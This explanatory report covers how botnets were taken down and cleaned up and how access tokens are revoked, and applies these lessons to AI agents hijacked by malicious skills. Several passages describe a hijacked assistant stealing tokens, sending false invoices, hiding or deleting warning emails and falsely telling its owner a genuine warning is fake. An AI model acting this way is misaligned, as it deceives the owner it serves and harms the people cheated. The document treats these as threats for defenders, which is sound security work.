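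The effects of cheaper measures have sometimes lasted longer than those of seizures. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning people that buying attacks is illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while those elsewhere continued to rise, according to earlier research that Vu and colleagues summarise. The effect ended soon after the advertisements stopped. Such warnings probably work better on teenagers who don't realise they are committing a crime than on people who make their living from fraud.

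### Objections to takedowns

Critics argue that a takedown merely sends customers, or even bots, to a rival. This happened in August 2025, when Aisuru gained devices that Rapper Bot had lost. After the booter closures of 2018, one large surviving site took over much of the market. Seizing four competing botnets on the same day was a sensible response, because none of them could immediately take over the others' devices. It did not stop new competitors, because the vulnerable devices were still there.

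Zach Edwards of Infoblox told CyberScoop the situation was a "merry-go-round" but still thought the March seizures were worth celebrating. The booter study gives his view some support. Sites that have to return under new names every few months lose customers, and Vu and colleagues argue that repeated pressure could leave the business to a smaller group of skilled people.

A more serious objection is that a court in one country may authorise action that affects computers in a hundred others, whose innocent owners have no chance to contest it. The people who took down Coreflood limited their stop command to American computers for this reason, whereas the German police's Emotet update went to bots around the world. A sinkhole that sends no orders is much easier to justify, because it changes nothing on the machines.

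Seizing a shared service can also harm people whose computers aren't infected. In June 2014, Microsoft persuaded a court in Nevada to give it control of 22 domains belonging to No-IP, a company whose customers use its domain names to reach their home computers. Microsoft meant to block only the customers who were criminals, but its servers could not handle the traffic, and No-IP said millions of legitimate users lost service. Microsoft returned the domains within days. A judge who hears only from the company requesting an order may not learn how many other people depend on the service.

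Some hosting companies, known as bulletproof hosts, provide safe havens by deliberately ignoring complaints and operating where foreign police have little influence. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) describes how, after authorities and others disrupted several long-established hosts, new ones replaced them. Unit 42's analysis placed the servers behind the newest version of Kimwolf in Russia.

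Defenders do not always need the safe haven's cooperation. GameOver Zeus had a Russian operator, but American courts had authority over the registries and internet providers that its victims used. An operator can also live somewhere easier for police to reach than the servers, as the arrest in Ottawa shows. This argument is weaker for the Ethereum directory. Defenders may still get individual lookup services to refuse the request, or persuade internet providers to block the server once they know its address, but they would have to repeat the work each time the operator moved.

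### Taking down a fleet of hijacked agents

Suppose a malicious skill has hijacked 50,000 assistants. It fetches new instructions from a website and has sent the attacker copies of the owners' access tokens. If police seize only the website, the attacker can still use the tokens. If one email company cancels its tokens first, the attacker learns that someone has noticed and may hurry to empty the payment accounts. The skill registry, the model providers and the companies that run the accounts would have to act at the same time, as the defenders did against GameOver Zeus.

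Joint action against hijacked agents could be easier in one respect than it was against Conficker, because a few large companies run most of the models and mailboxes. For Conficker, ICANN had to approach the registries for 110 domain endings in four weeks. But those registries all had the same list of names to block, whereas a mail company and a model provider would first have to work out which of their accounts belonged to the same victim. Privacy law may also limit what they can tell each other.

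Companies can often suspend accounts or block a skill under their own terms of service without a court order. They might still want one before interrupting service for thousands of innocent paying customers. Prosecutors could prepare by drafting template requests and agreeing in advance which court would hear them. No-IP's experience is a reason to give owners a quick way to recover a wrongly suspended agent.

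Sending hijacked agents a stop command, as officials did with Coreflood, would be riskier. Ordinary malware carries out a command the same way each time, so officials can test the command before sending it. A hijacked agent might ignore a stop message, or misinterpret it and delete its owner's files. Officials would also be planting instructions in private people's assistants, as the attacker did. A model provider can stop the agent without relying on it to follow an instruction.

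Some hijackings would leave police with no control server to seize, because a thief with copied tokens doesn't need one. If an attacker sends orders through a shared document, the company that stores it can delete it, but only after somebody finds it among billions of others. In such cases, defenders would have to revoke the tokens for each account, or find and arrest the person using them.

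## How a hijacked agent's access can be cut off

Defenders can stop a hijacked agent without access to its owner's computer, because the agent relies on services run by outside companies. The company that hosts an account can revoke one agent's access token or disable an application for everyone who uses it. The model provider can suspend service, and a skill registry can remove a malicious skill.

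Suppose a malicious skill has hijacked a florist's assistant, and the attacker has copied its access tokens for her mailbox at one company and her files at another. If the mail company revokes the mailbox token, the attacker loses the mailbox but can still open the files. The mail company could instead disable the assistant's whole application, which would protect every other customer but also cut off those whose agents were working normally. The attacker could still open the florist's files until the storage company acted too.

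If the model provider suspends the florist's account, her assistant stops working, but the attacker can still use both tokens. Deleting the skill from the registry stops others from installing it but leaves her copy in place, as happened with the skills that ClawHub deleted.

### The Google Docs worm

In May 2017, Gmail users received emails that looked like invitations from a contact to open a shared document. The link led to a real Google sign-in page, where an application called "Google Docs" asked for access to the user's account. According to Gizmodo, an attacker had registered the application with Google under that name. If the user agreed, the application sent the same invitation to the user's contacts. Users did not have to reveal a password or install anything.

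According to Gizmodo, members of Google's security team said they disabled the application 30 minutes after someone reported it. Google's *Protecting you against phishing* says the company ended the campaign within an hour of detecting it and revoked all the access that users had granted. Victims did not have to do anything.

Google said the worm affected fewer than 0.1% of its users. Gmail had about a billion users, so Threatpost reported up to a million victims. Even a tenth of that would be more than the number of devices Mirai infected in its first 20 hours. Google found that the worm had used contact information and exposed no other data.

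Google could act quickly because it ran the mailboxes, issued the tokens and kept the list of registered applications. All the victims had also given access to the same fake application. The worm was easy to notice, since it sent invitations from each new victim's account to people who might report them. A hijacked assistant today, however, may hold tokens from half a dozen companies.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

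Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to answer visitors. Its owner, Salesloft, held tokens that connected Drift to customers' other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. In 2025 a thief broke into Salesloft, copied the tokens and used them to take data directly from those systems. Google's investigators told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

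The dates come from Salesloft's *Trust Center*, from Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, and from Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 22 | Earliest known activity by the intruder at Salesloft |
| August 8 | The thief starts using stolen tokens on customers' Salesforce accounts |
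| August 12 | The thief enters Cloudflare's Salesforce account |
| August 17 | The thief copies the text of Cloudflare's support cases |
| August 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| August 23 | Salesloft and Salesforce tell Cloudflare about the theft |
| August 28 | Google confirms that the thief also took tokens for Drift's email connection |
| September 5 to 16 | Salesloft takes Drift offline |

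The mass revocation came almost five months after the intrusion began and 12 days after the thief first used the tokens. The thief had copied Cloudflare's data three days before the revocation, in just over three minutes.

Revoking the tokens also did not disable the passwords and keys in the stolen data, which Larsen and colleagues believe were the thief's main target. Cloudflare's customers had sometimes pasted such keys into support requests. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all, though it saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

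The first revocation also missed some of Drift's connections. On August 9, the thief had used the email tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, although Salesloft initially said that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were safe. Google revoked those tokens and disabled Drift's connection to Workspace. Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, which work like passwords for software. Salesloft could not cancel these keys, so each customer had to cancel them with the company that issued them.

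### Why access can continue after revocation

An agent often holds two kinds of token for an account. The access token opens the account and may last an hour. The refresh token lasts longer and lets the agent get a new access token when the old one expires. Cancelling the agent's permission stops it from getting new access tokens, but the one it already has may keep working until it expires.

A hijacked agent can still get into an account minutes after the owner cancels its permission, because many services check an access token without contacting the company that issued it. The token contains its permissions and expiry time, and a digital signature that shows nobody has altered them. If the signature is valid and the token hasn't expired, the service lets the agent in.

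Suppose the florist cancels her assistant's permission at noon, just after the attacker has obtained a token that is valid for 60 minutes. If the service does not check with the issuer again, the attacker can use the account until 1 p.m. A token issued at 11:20 would stop working at 12:20. If a company cancelled 50,000 agents' permissions at noon and their tokens had been issued at random times over the previous hour, about 25,000 tokens would still work at 12:30 and about 8,300 at 12:50.

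The delay is similar in practice. Microsoft warns that someone whose account has been deleted could keep access to Azure DevOps, its service for software teams, for up to an hour if the service cuts off access only when the token expires. ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) puts the delay at up to 90 minutes for Entra ID, which organisations use to sign staff in to Microsoft's services.

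The simplest remedy is to shorten token lifetimes. If tokens lasted ten minutes, the attacker would lose access by 12:10. But every agent would have to request a new token six times as often, and a brief fault at the issuer would lock out honest users sooner. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable "without eliminating risks". Ten-minute tokens also wouldn't have stopped the thief who copied Cloudflare's support cases, who needed less than ten minutes.

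A service could instead check the token with its issuer at every use. This would close the gap, but according to ERNW, Microsoft considers the extra traffic too expensive.

### Security alerts between companies

The issuer can also alert the service when something changes. If the issuer sent an alert at noon and the service received it a minute later, the florist's attacker would lose access at 12:01 instead of 1 p.m.

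In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025), which develops standards for signing in, approved three specifications for such alerts. The Shared Signals Framework sets out how companies deliver them, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers changes during a session, and RISC covers changes to an account's security. Companies including Apple, IBM and Okta have adopted them. The alerts can pass between companies, so an email provider that discovered a hijacked account could warn a shop where the owner uses that account to sign in. They can also apply to agents, since *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) includes "human or robotic users".

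Microsoft already uses a system based on CAEP, and ERNW tested how quickly it cut off access. SharePoint and Teams usually took 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange, Microsoft's email service, often took up to five minutes. A rule that blocked connections from unapproved networks took effect immediately in every test. ERNW measured each combination of service and event only three times, so the figures are rough, but even the slow results are much shorter than an hour.

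However, only 33 of the 740 Microsoft services that ERNW could check supported the alerts, and outside companies had no public way to connect their services. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) adds that Microsoft's own programs do not always request tokens that the alerts can cancel. It also describes coverage as much narrower than expected more than four years after the system's general release.

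Microsoft lets some tokens last longer than usual, up to 28 hours, because it assumes an alert will end them early if necessary. If nobody noticed a theft, the stolen token could keep working until it expired. ERNW found these longer lifetimes in only 7 of the 33 services, and an administrator can shorten them by setting how often users must sign in.

Narrowing an agent's permissions can take longer than cancelling them. Microsoft says some changes to access rules and group membership may need up to a day to take effect, and advises administrators in a hurry to revoke the user's sessions. An administrator who wants to leave a suspicious agent with only harmless permissions might therefore do better to cut it off completely and restore some access later.

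Companies also need to implement the alerts in compatible ways. The OpenID Foundation has drafted a profile for this purpose, but its working group decided in September 2026 to revise the draft and restart the review, according to the foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

### Suspending the model and removing the skill

Model providers have shown that they can cut off many agents at once, although for reasons unrelated to hijacking. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped customers from using their Claude subscriptions to run outside agents such as OpenClaw, though customers could still use the same models if they paid separately. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that the company announced the change late on a Friday and that users scrambled over the weekend. Axios describes the move as part of AI companies'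 efforts to control costs and capacity.

A provider could use the same power to stop a hijacked fleet without knowing which companies held the owners' accounts. However, an owner who mistook the suspension for a billing problem might connect the assistant to another provider's model or to an open-weight model on their own machine. Either model would then read the same malicious instructions in the assistant's files.

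Removing a skill from a registry works best before many people have installed it. In the Drift case, Salesforce revoked the application's tokens and took it off the marketplace. The removal kept new customers from connecting Drift, but only the revocation affected customers who had already connected it. Skill registries could do more if assistants regularly checked installed skills against a list of removed ones and refused to load any matches.

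### New controls for agents

An online service often cannot tell an agent from its owner, so it may have to lock out both. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends tokens that name the owner and the agent separately. With these tokens, the florist's mail company could block her assistant while she went on answering customers herself. The company's records would also show which messages the assistant had sent.

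Microsoft and Okta have developed separate identities for companies' agents. By May 2026, Microsoft's documentation covered how to set access rules for these identities and appoint people to manage them, according to Entra Diff (2026).

South distinguishes between cancelling an agent's tokens and removing its identity. If a company cancels only the tokens, other systems may still list the agent as trusted, which could help an attacker regain access. The company should therefore delete a compromised identity from every system, including its partners' access lists.

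Agents that delegate work are harder to cut off. One agent may give another a token with narrower permissions, and with some kinds of token it can do so without contacting the issuer. Cancelling the first agent's access may then leave the second agent's access in place. South calls revocation in such systems a "largely unsolved" problem and suggests limiting how many actions a token allows. If the florist's assistant had a token for 20 emails, an attacker with access until 1 p.m. could send no more than 20. Like the mail companies' own sending limits, this would do more to hinder a worm than to prevent a single false invoice.

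Payments can have even narrower limits. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which South also describes, uses one signed record of what the user asked for and another of the specific purchase. An agent can create the second record itself only if the purchase exactly meets conditions the user has already approved, so the protection depends on how specific those conditions are.

Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes the closest thing to an emergency stop, a Microsoft feature that lets an administrator mark an application as compromised. This revokes the application's access and makes users sign in to it again. A separate rule can then block the application. This kind of immediate revocation works only for requests through Microsoft Graph, a shared gateway to the company's services, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload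 identities*. It would not cancel an agent's tokens for a bank or another company's mail service.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Its February draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposed a project to show how companies could identify their agents, limit their permissions and record their actions. In the draft, NIST asked the public how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. NIST received more than 600 responses, but *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a notice for a November talk, still described the project as planned.

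Booth and colleagues limited the first stage to agents inside businesses, where administrators have more control, and left personal agents for possible later work. That is a sensible place to start, but it does not help someone who runs OpenClaw at home without an administrator. Agents that operate a web browser are also harder to cut off, because they can act through the owner's own login. South warns that they bypass the permission system entirely, so a website may have to end the owner's session to stop the agent.

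### Objections to cutting agents off

Mass revocation can interrupt services that people rely on. Drift disappeared from its customers' websites for 11 days. Salesforce also disconnected Salesloft's main sales product, so some users could not see their deals and forecasts. The investigators later found no sign of the attacker in that product's systems beyond limited reconnaissance.

Revoking Drift's own tokens was still the right decision. Salesloft could not be sure which ones the thief had copied, and a customer whose token had not been stolen could reconnect Drift to Salesforce by logging in again. Disconnecting the main product is harder to defend in hindsight, but Salesforce did not yet know how far the intruder had got. Recovery can also take longer than a new login, as it did when Salesloft's staff had to help customers reconcile their records before turning the main connection back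 on.

Revocation does not work on a stored password. The service cannot tell a thief with the right password from the owner, so the owner has to change the password. A stolen private key to a cryptocurrency wallet is worse, because the owner has to move the money to a new wallet before the thief takes it. The skills on ClawHub that requested passwords and private keys created this problem.

Owners can avoid some of this by giving agents access tokens instead of passwords wherever a service allows it. A password change can also trigger an alert that ends existing sessions, as in the Microsoft services that support alerts. Neither measure helps with keys that someone has pasted into an old email. Owners have to find and replace those one at a time, as Cloudflare did.

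A more political objection is that these controls let a few companies cut off many agents. The companies can make mistakes, and they may have commercial reasons to act. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked outside tools that imitated Claude Code. VentureBeat reports that the company's abuse filters also banned some accounts by mistake, and that it was reversing those bans. Google restricted accounts over the use of outside tools such as OpenClaw, then announced an automatic reversal for everyone affected, according to *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a thread on its developer forum.

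But the companies already have this power, and declining to use it against hijackings would not take it away. Restricting how they use it would be more useful. They could suspend individual agents before suspending whole products, tell owners why, and have a person review appeals quickly. A company that cuts off a competitor's agent on security grounds should also have to show its evidence to an independent reviewer, even if it cannot publish the details during the attack.

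## How owners were warned and devices cleaned

Seizing a botnet's servers leaves the malware on infected devices, along with the flaw or password that let it in. Some malware also prevents repairs. Conficker switched off Windows updates and popular antivirus programs and blocked websites where owners might have found help.

Someone has to persuade the owners to clean their machines, or clean the machines for them. Warnings alone have often achieved little, but owners respond much better when their internet provider disconnects them.

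### Conficker after six years

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) compared Conficker cleanup in 62 countries, using records from the botnet's sinkhole from February 2009 to September 2014. The attackers had abandoned the botnet, and Microsoft had already fixed the flaw it exploited, so the decline in infections mostly reflected owners cleaning or replacing their computers.

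The researchers counted the addresses that contacted the sinkhole each hour and divided by the number of broadband subscribers. Infections typically peaked around the end of 2010 and then shrank by a fairly constant percentage each week. If a country had *H* bots at its peak, it had about *H* × e^(−*γt*) left after *t* weeks, where *γ* is the weekly rate of decline. The median *γ* was 0.009, which is a decline of 37% a year. At that rate, a botnet takes about 18 months to halve and five years to lose nine tenths of its bots. Nearly a million computers still had Conficker six years after the defenders cut it off.

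Some countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national cleanup centres, which collected reports of infected machines, passed them to internet providers and helped owners through websites or call centres. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that countries with centres cleaned up faster. If the centres had no effect, a gap as large as the one observed would still arise by chance more than half the time. But only a handful of countries had centres, so the comparison could have missed a modest benefit. Staff in Germany also said that much of the country's work on Conficker had happened before its centre opened in 2010.

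Unlicensed software and a country's level of technological development mattered much more. Together they explained 78% of the variation in peak infections among users of vulnerable Windows versions. People with unlicensed copies often turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable the software. In many countries Conficker also declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, which suggests that owners of infected computers were slower than average to replace them.

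Internet providers may have ignored Conficker because its operators could no longer use it. Asghari and colleagues think this was a mistake, because a computer with an old, harmless infection was often open to a new, dangerous one. In late 2014, 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus also appeared in Conficker's records. When they compared the addresses day by day, the overlap was 6%, still high for two infections that each affected a small share of households.

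### Quarantine by internet providers

An internet provider, unlike a national centre, can interrupt the owner's connection. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, tested this with a European provider whose customers had devices infected with Mirai. They randomly assigned customers to quarantine, an email or no warning for 14 days. Customers in quarantine could reach only 41 approved websites, including webmail and online banking. Any other page led to a notice about the infection. Customers could restore the connection themselves by filling in a form about what they had done to deal with it.

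| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Quarantine and email | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |

Quarantine had a measurable effect, but the emails did not. The groups were small, so the gap between 74% and 92% amounts to only seven or eight households. A customer counted as clean only if none of the three monitoring sources detected the infection again for 21 days.

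The cleanup rate among people who received no warning was high, probably because people often switch off or unplug devices at home, which removes Mirai. Among the provider's business customers, whose devices are more likely to run all the time, only 58% were clean after two weeks without a warning.

Çetin and colleagues could not explain why so few infections returned. Of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier, only five had another infection in the next five months. Yet when the researchers restarted seven vulnerable devices in a laboratory and reconnected them to the internet, Mirai reinfected six of them, after less than two minutes on average for a router and 47 minutes for the slowest device. Some customers had disconnected the device or reset their router, but the infection also rarely returned for customers who had received no warning.

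About a third of quarantined customers ran an antivirus program on their PC, which does not clean an infected camera. Around 40% disconnected a device, which is crude but works even if the customer has misunderstood the problem. About one customer in six said quarantine kept them from working, and a few threatened to leave the provider.

### How well owners follow instructions

*User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications* (Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues, 2021) reports what people did after a warning in a later Dutch trial with 177 customers. The instructions had five steps: find the connected devices, change their passwords, restart them, reset the router and change its password. Of the 50 warned people interviewed, 92% said they had taken at least one step, but only 24% said they had taken all five.

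Completing all five steps raised the probability of a successful cleanup by 32%, while competing malware on the home network lowered it by 54%. Half of the quarantined customers said they acted because they wanted their internet back. The answers are self-reported. One customer blamed a smart meter, a type of device with no known attacks, and some customers probably wanted to sound competent.

Those studies concerned malware that a restart removes. QSnatch, which infects network storage devices made by QNAP, survives a restart, steals passwords and changes the address the device fetches its updates from. *Difficult for Thee, But Not for Me* (Rodríguez, Fukkink and colleagues, 2022) compared 228 customers with QSnatch to others with Mirai or Windows malware. The average QSnatch infection lasted five times as long as a Mirai infection, and 30% of the customers with QSnatch still had it after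 six months.

QNAP's advice listed 84 actions, which the internet provider cut to nine steps. Most of the owners interviewed were technically skilled, and a majority worked in IT. They did not find the steps difficult, but some put the job off until a weekend. Less experienced owners might never have finished it. QSnatch is a better guide to hijacked agents than Mirai, because an agent's owner also has to do several things correctly and cannot expect the problem to disappear by accident.

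### Japan's NOTICE programme

Japan tries to find vulnerable devices before criminals do. In 2018 it changed the law to let the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a state research institute, try logging in to other people's devices with easily guessed passwords. NICT's NOTICE programme began doing so in February 2019. When a login works, NICT tells the internet provider, which warns the customer.

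Eto and Kasama (2025) report in *The Achievements of the NOTICE Project over the Past Five Years* that NOTICE tested about 112 million addresses with some 600 combinations of username and password. It sent providers 61,845 reports in the 2023 financial year. The monthly number of devices vulnerable through Telnet and SSH, two older remote login systems, fell from 2,005 in December 2020 to 1,365 three years later. Some of those 1,365 were newly connected, so owners probably fixed more devices than the net drop of 640. Without a comparison group, though, it is impossible to tell how many owners would have replaced or secured their devices anyway.

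The programme drew criticism over privacy when it began. According to Technology Decisions' *Japan to test for vulnerable IoT devices*, NICT replied that it would not intrude on any devices and would collect only the information needed for the survey. Logging in with a guessed password is still an intrusion in the ordinary sense, even if the tester stops there. But the programme's legal basis, published purpose and narrow limits make it much easier to defend than a secret search. Parliament made the power permanent in 2023.

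NOTICE has had more trouble getting owners to believe its warnings. *IoT は増え続けるのに、なぜセキュリティは追いつかないのか* (Takashima, 2026) describes a test in which people looked through an inbox containing one of the programme's emails. Only 5% found it noteworthy. About half of the others had not noticed it, and 89% of those who had took it for spam or thought it did not concern them.

The programme has succeeded more clearly when a company could act for many owners at once. After an internet provider for apartment buildings blocked outside access to one router model, detections of it fell by about 90%. In another case, a manufacturer released a fix while NOTICE sent warnings, and the number of devices spreading malware fell from about 6,000 to 2,000.

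Counts of infected devices are becoming harder to interpret. Eto's *IoT 機器調査から見える技術基準適合機器のセキュリティ対応状況* (2025) reports that in April 2025 NOTICE detected up to 1,011 apparently Mirai-infected devices a day. But JPCERT/CC's *TSUBAME Report Overflow (Jan-Mar 2026)* (2026) found that by March 2026 only about 30% of the Japanese devices searching for Telnet logins showed Mirai's characteristic traffic. Mirai detections could therefore fall because other malware has replaced it, even if just as many devices are infected.

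### Removing malware without asking

Police can avoid the problem of owners ignoring warnings by removing the malware themselves, as they did with Emotet. In August 2023 the FBI did the same with Qakbot, malware that often led to ransomware infections. The U.S. Department of Justice counted more than 700,000 infected computers, including over 200,000 in the United States. With a court's approval, the FBI redirected the infected computers to its own servers and had them download a program that removed Qakbot. The program left behind any other malware that Qakbot had installed. By December, Microsoft was reporting a small new Qakbot campaign.

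PlugX, malware that Chinese state-backed hackers used for spying, contained a command to delete itself. The French security company Sekoia found its control server in September 2023, and French police had taken control of the infrastructure by July 2024, according to Courthouse News Service. The FBI tested the delete command to check that it would not disrupt a computer's normal functions or collect the computer's contents. The Justice Department reported that the FBI removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks under nine warrants, the last of which expired on January 3, 2025.

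Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* describes similar operations in ten countries, which sent 59,475 removal commands to 5,539 addresses, or almost 11 per address. Some computers may have needed several attempts, so the number of commands may not equal the number of computers cleaned.

None of the American owners had agreed to this. The court approved the operation in August, but officials did not disclose it until January, according to The Record. The FBI then notified owners through their internet providers. Critics can reasonably object that testing a command on some computers does not prove it is safe on thousands of others, one of which might control a factory machine. Deleting the malware may also destroy evidence that an owner needs to find out what the hackers took.

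Asking owners first would have been difficult, because officials knew the devices' addresses but not the owners' names, and many owners would have ignored the request. The owners had agreed to neither the spying nor the removal. Removal therefore seems justified when the malware is dangerous and the command is narrow and well tested, but officials should tell owners within days unless a judge finds a specific reason to wait.

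In the 2024 operation against the Moobot botnet, officials deleted malicious files from infected routers and changed the firewall settings to block remote access. The Justice Department described the firewall change as reversible and temporary, meant to last until owners could secure the routers themselves.

### Cleaning a hijacked agent

Restarting a camera removed Mirai because the malware was stored only in its working memory, which empties when the power goes off. But restarting an agent such as OpenClaw reloads anything the attacker planted in its files. A restart also has no effect on copied access tokens or on false messages already in other people's inboxes.

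Suppose the florist discovers that a malicious skill has hijacked her assistant. If money has left her account, she should call her bank first, since it may still be able to stop the payment. She should then shut down the assistant and save a copy of its files and logs, which she will need to work out what it did. If the skill installed malware on her computer, she has to clean it or use another computer before choosing new passwords, or the attacker could steal those too.

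She then has to revoke the assistant's tokens and replace every credential it could reach, including passwords in its files and keys in old emails. She also has to check each account for changes, because an attacker who has been in her mailbox may have set up automatic forwarding, connected another application or changed the address for resetting her password.

Besides removing the skill, she has to delete any task it scheduled on the computer and anything it wrote to the assistant's memory. She could ask the assistant to find the planted text, and some models have deleted such text without being asked. But the model would have to read the attacker's instructions to judge them, and it might follow them. A fresh installation with an empty memory is safer. She can then add back notes that she has read herself.

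This removes some of what made the assistant useful to her. Restoring a backup from before the hijacking would preserve more, but she may not know when the hijacking began. Developers could make cleanup much easier by recording where each memory came from, so that an owner could delete everything the assistant had learned from one skill or email.

Finally, the florist has to review what the assistant did in her name. It may have sent messages, bought things, shared files or changed the bank details on an invoice. She needs to warn the people affected, preferably by phone, because they have little reason to trust another email from her address. If their own assistants read her messages, they should check those assistants too.

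Police could not easily clean a hijacked agent remotely. The PlugX malware had a delete command that removed only its own files, but text planted in an agent's memory sits among the owner's private notes. Someone would have to read those notes and decide which were genuine.

### Who can tell the owner

An internet provider can identify the customer behind an infected camera, but it often cannot tell which of the customer's devices is infected. The owner of a hijacked agent may need information from the model provider, the mail company and the skill registry. The registry's operator may know that a skill was malicious but not who installed it.

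Email is a poor way to warn an agent's owner, because the hijacked agent may read the message first. It could delete the warning or leave it out of the owner's email summary. If the owner asks the agent whether the warning is genuine, it may falsely answer no.

A notice on the login page or a message to the owner's phone would be harder for the agent to hide, provided the agent cannot read the phone's messages. The provider could also suspend the agent until the owner responds, which is the nearest equivalent to quarantine. Results from Çetin and colleagues suggest this would work better than a warning alone, but it would be expensive, because about half of the quarantined customers in their study called the help desk. If a model provider suspended 50,000 agents and their owners reacted similarly, roughly 25,000 of them would call.

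### Who pays

Most of the cost of cleaning devices has fallen on owners and internet providers. Noroozian points out in *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* that many of the infected devices are the providers' own routers, which gives them some reason to act. But quarantine costs money and annoys customers, while much of the benefit goes to strangers the botnet would have attacked. Çetin and colleagues suggest that governments may have to make providers legally responsible.

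Britain and the European Union have instead put new duties on manufacturers, Britain through the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act and the EU mainly through the Cyber Resilience Act. Separate EU rules have required basic security in most internet-connected wireless devices since August 2025.

| | Britain | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Consumer devices that connect to the internet or a network | Most connected hardware and software sold in the EU |
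| Starting date | April 29, 2024 | September 11, 2026 for reporting, and December 11, 2027 for most other duties |
| Passwords | No default password shared by many devices | Secure default settings and protection against unauthorised access |
| Security updates | The maker must say how long it will provide them, but can choose the period | Free updates, normally for at least five years |
| Reporting attacks | No general duty, though the maker must let people report flaws to it | A first report to the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and a warning to affected users |

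Japan's experience suggests that such rules help. It introduced a security standard for connected devices in 2020, and Takashima reports that fewer than 10% of the devices with weak passwords found in December 2025 were models released since then. Newer models have had less time to accumulate in people's homes, so the standard does not fully explain the low share. The standard also had gaps, since 45 of the 57 newer models that NOTICE had found by January 2025 had passed certification. Some let owners postpone changing the default password, and others accepted weak ones.

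Agent developers have fewer legal duties, which depend on how they supply the agent. The British law does not cover an assistant sold only as software. The Cyber Resilience Act covers commercial software that people install, so the developer of an installable assistant must already report a flaw that attackers are exploiting. The Act's broad definition of a flaw may include some forms of prompt injection, but regulators and courts have not settled this. From December 2027, the developer must also let users return the product to its original state, which would help remove planted memories.

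An assistant that people use entirely through a website will usually fall outside the act, as will free software that nobody supplies commercially, so the author of a free skill may owe its users nothing under this law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but only events such as deaths, major property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure count, and one false invoice is unlikely to qualify. Data protection law can require a company to tell people about a breach of their personal data, though it may be unclear whose breach it is when someone's own assistant gave the data away.

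None of these duties requires a developer to clean a hijacked agent or repay the people it cheated. New EU product liability rules, which apply to products sold after December 9, 2026, cover defective software and allow claims for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for purely financial losses. A customer of the florist who paid a false invoice would have to seek a refund from the bank. In Britain, banks must refund many victims of this kind of fraud up to £85,000, so a bank may pay for a hijacking that a model provider or skill registry was better placed to prevent.
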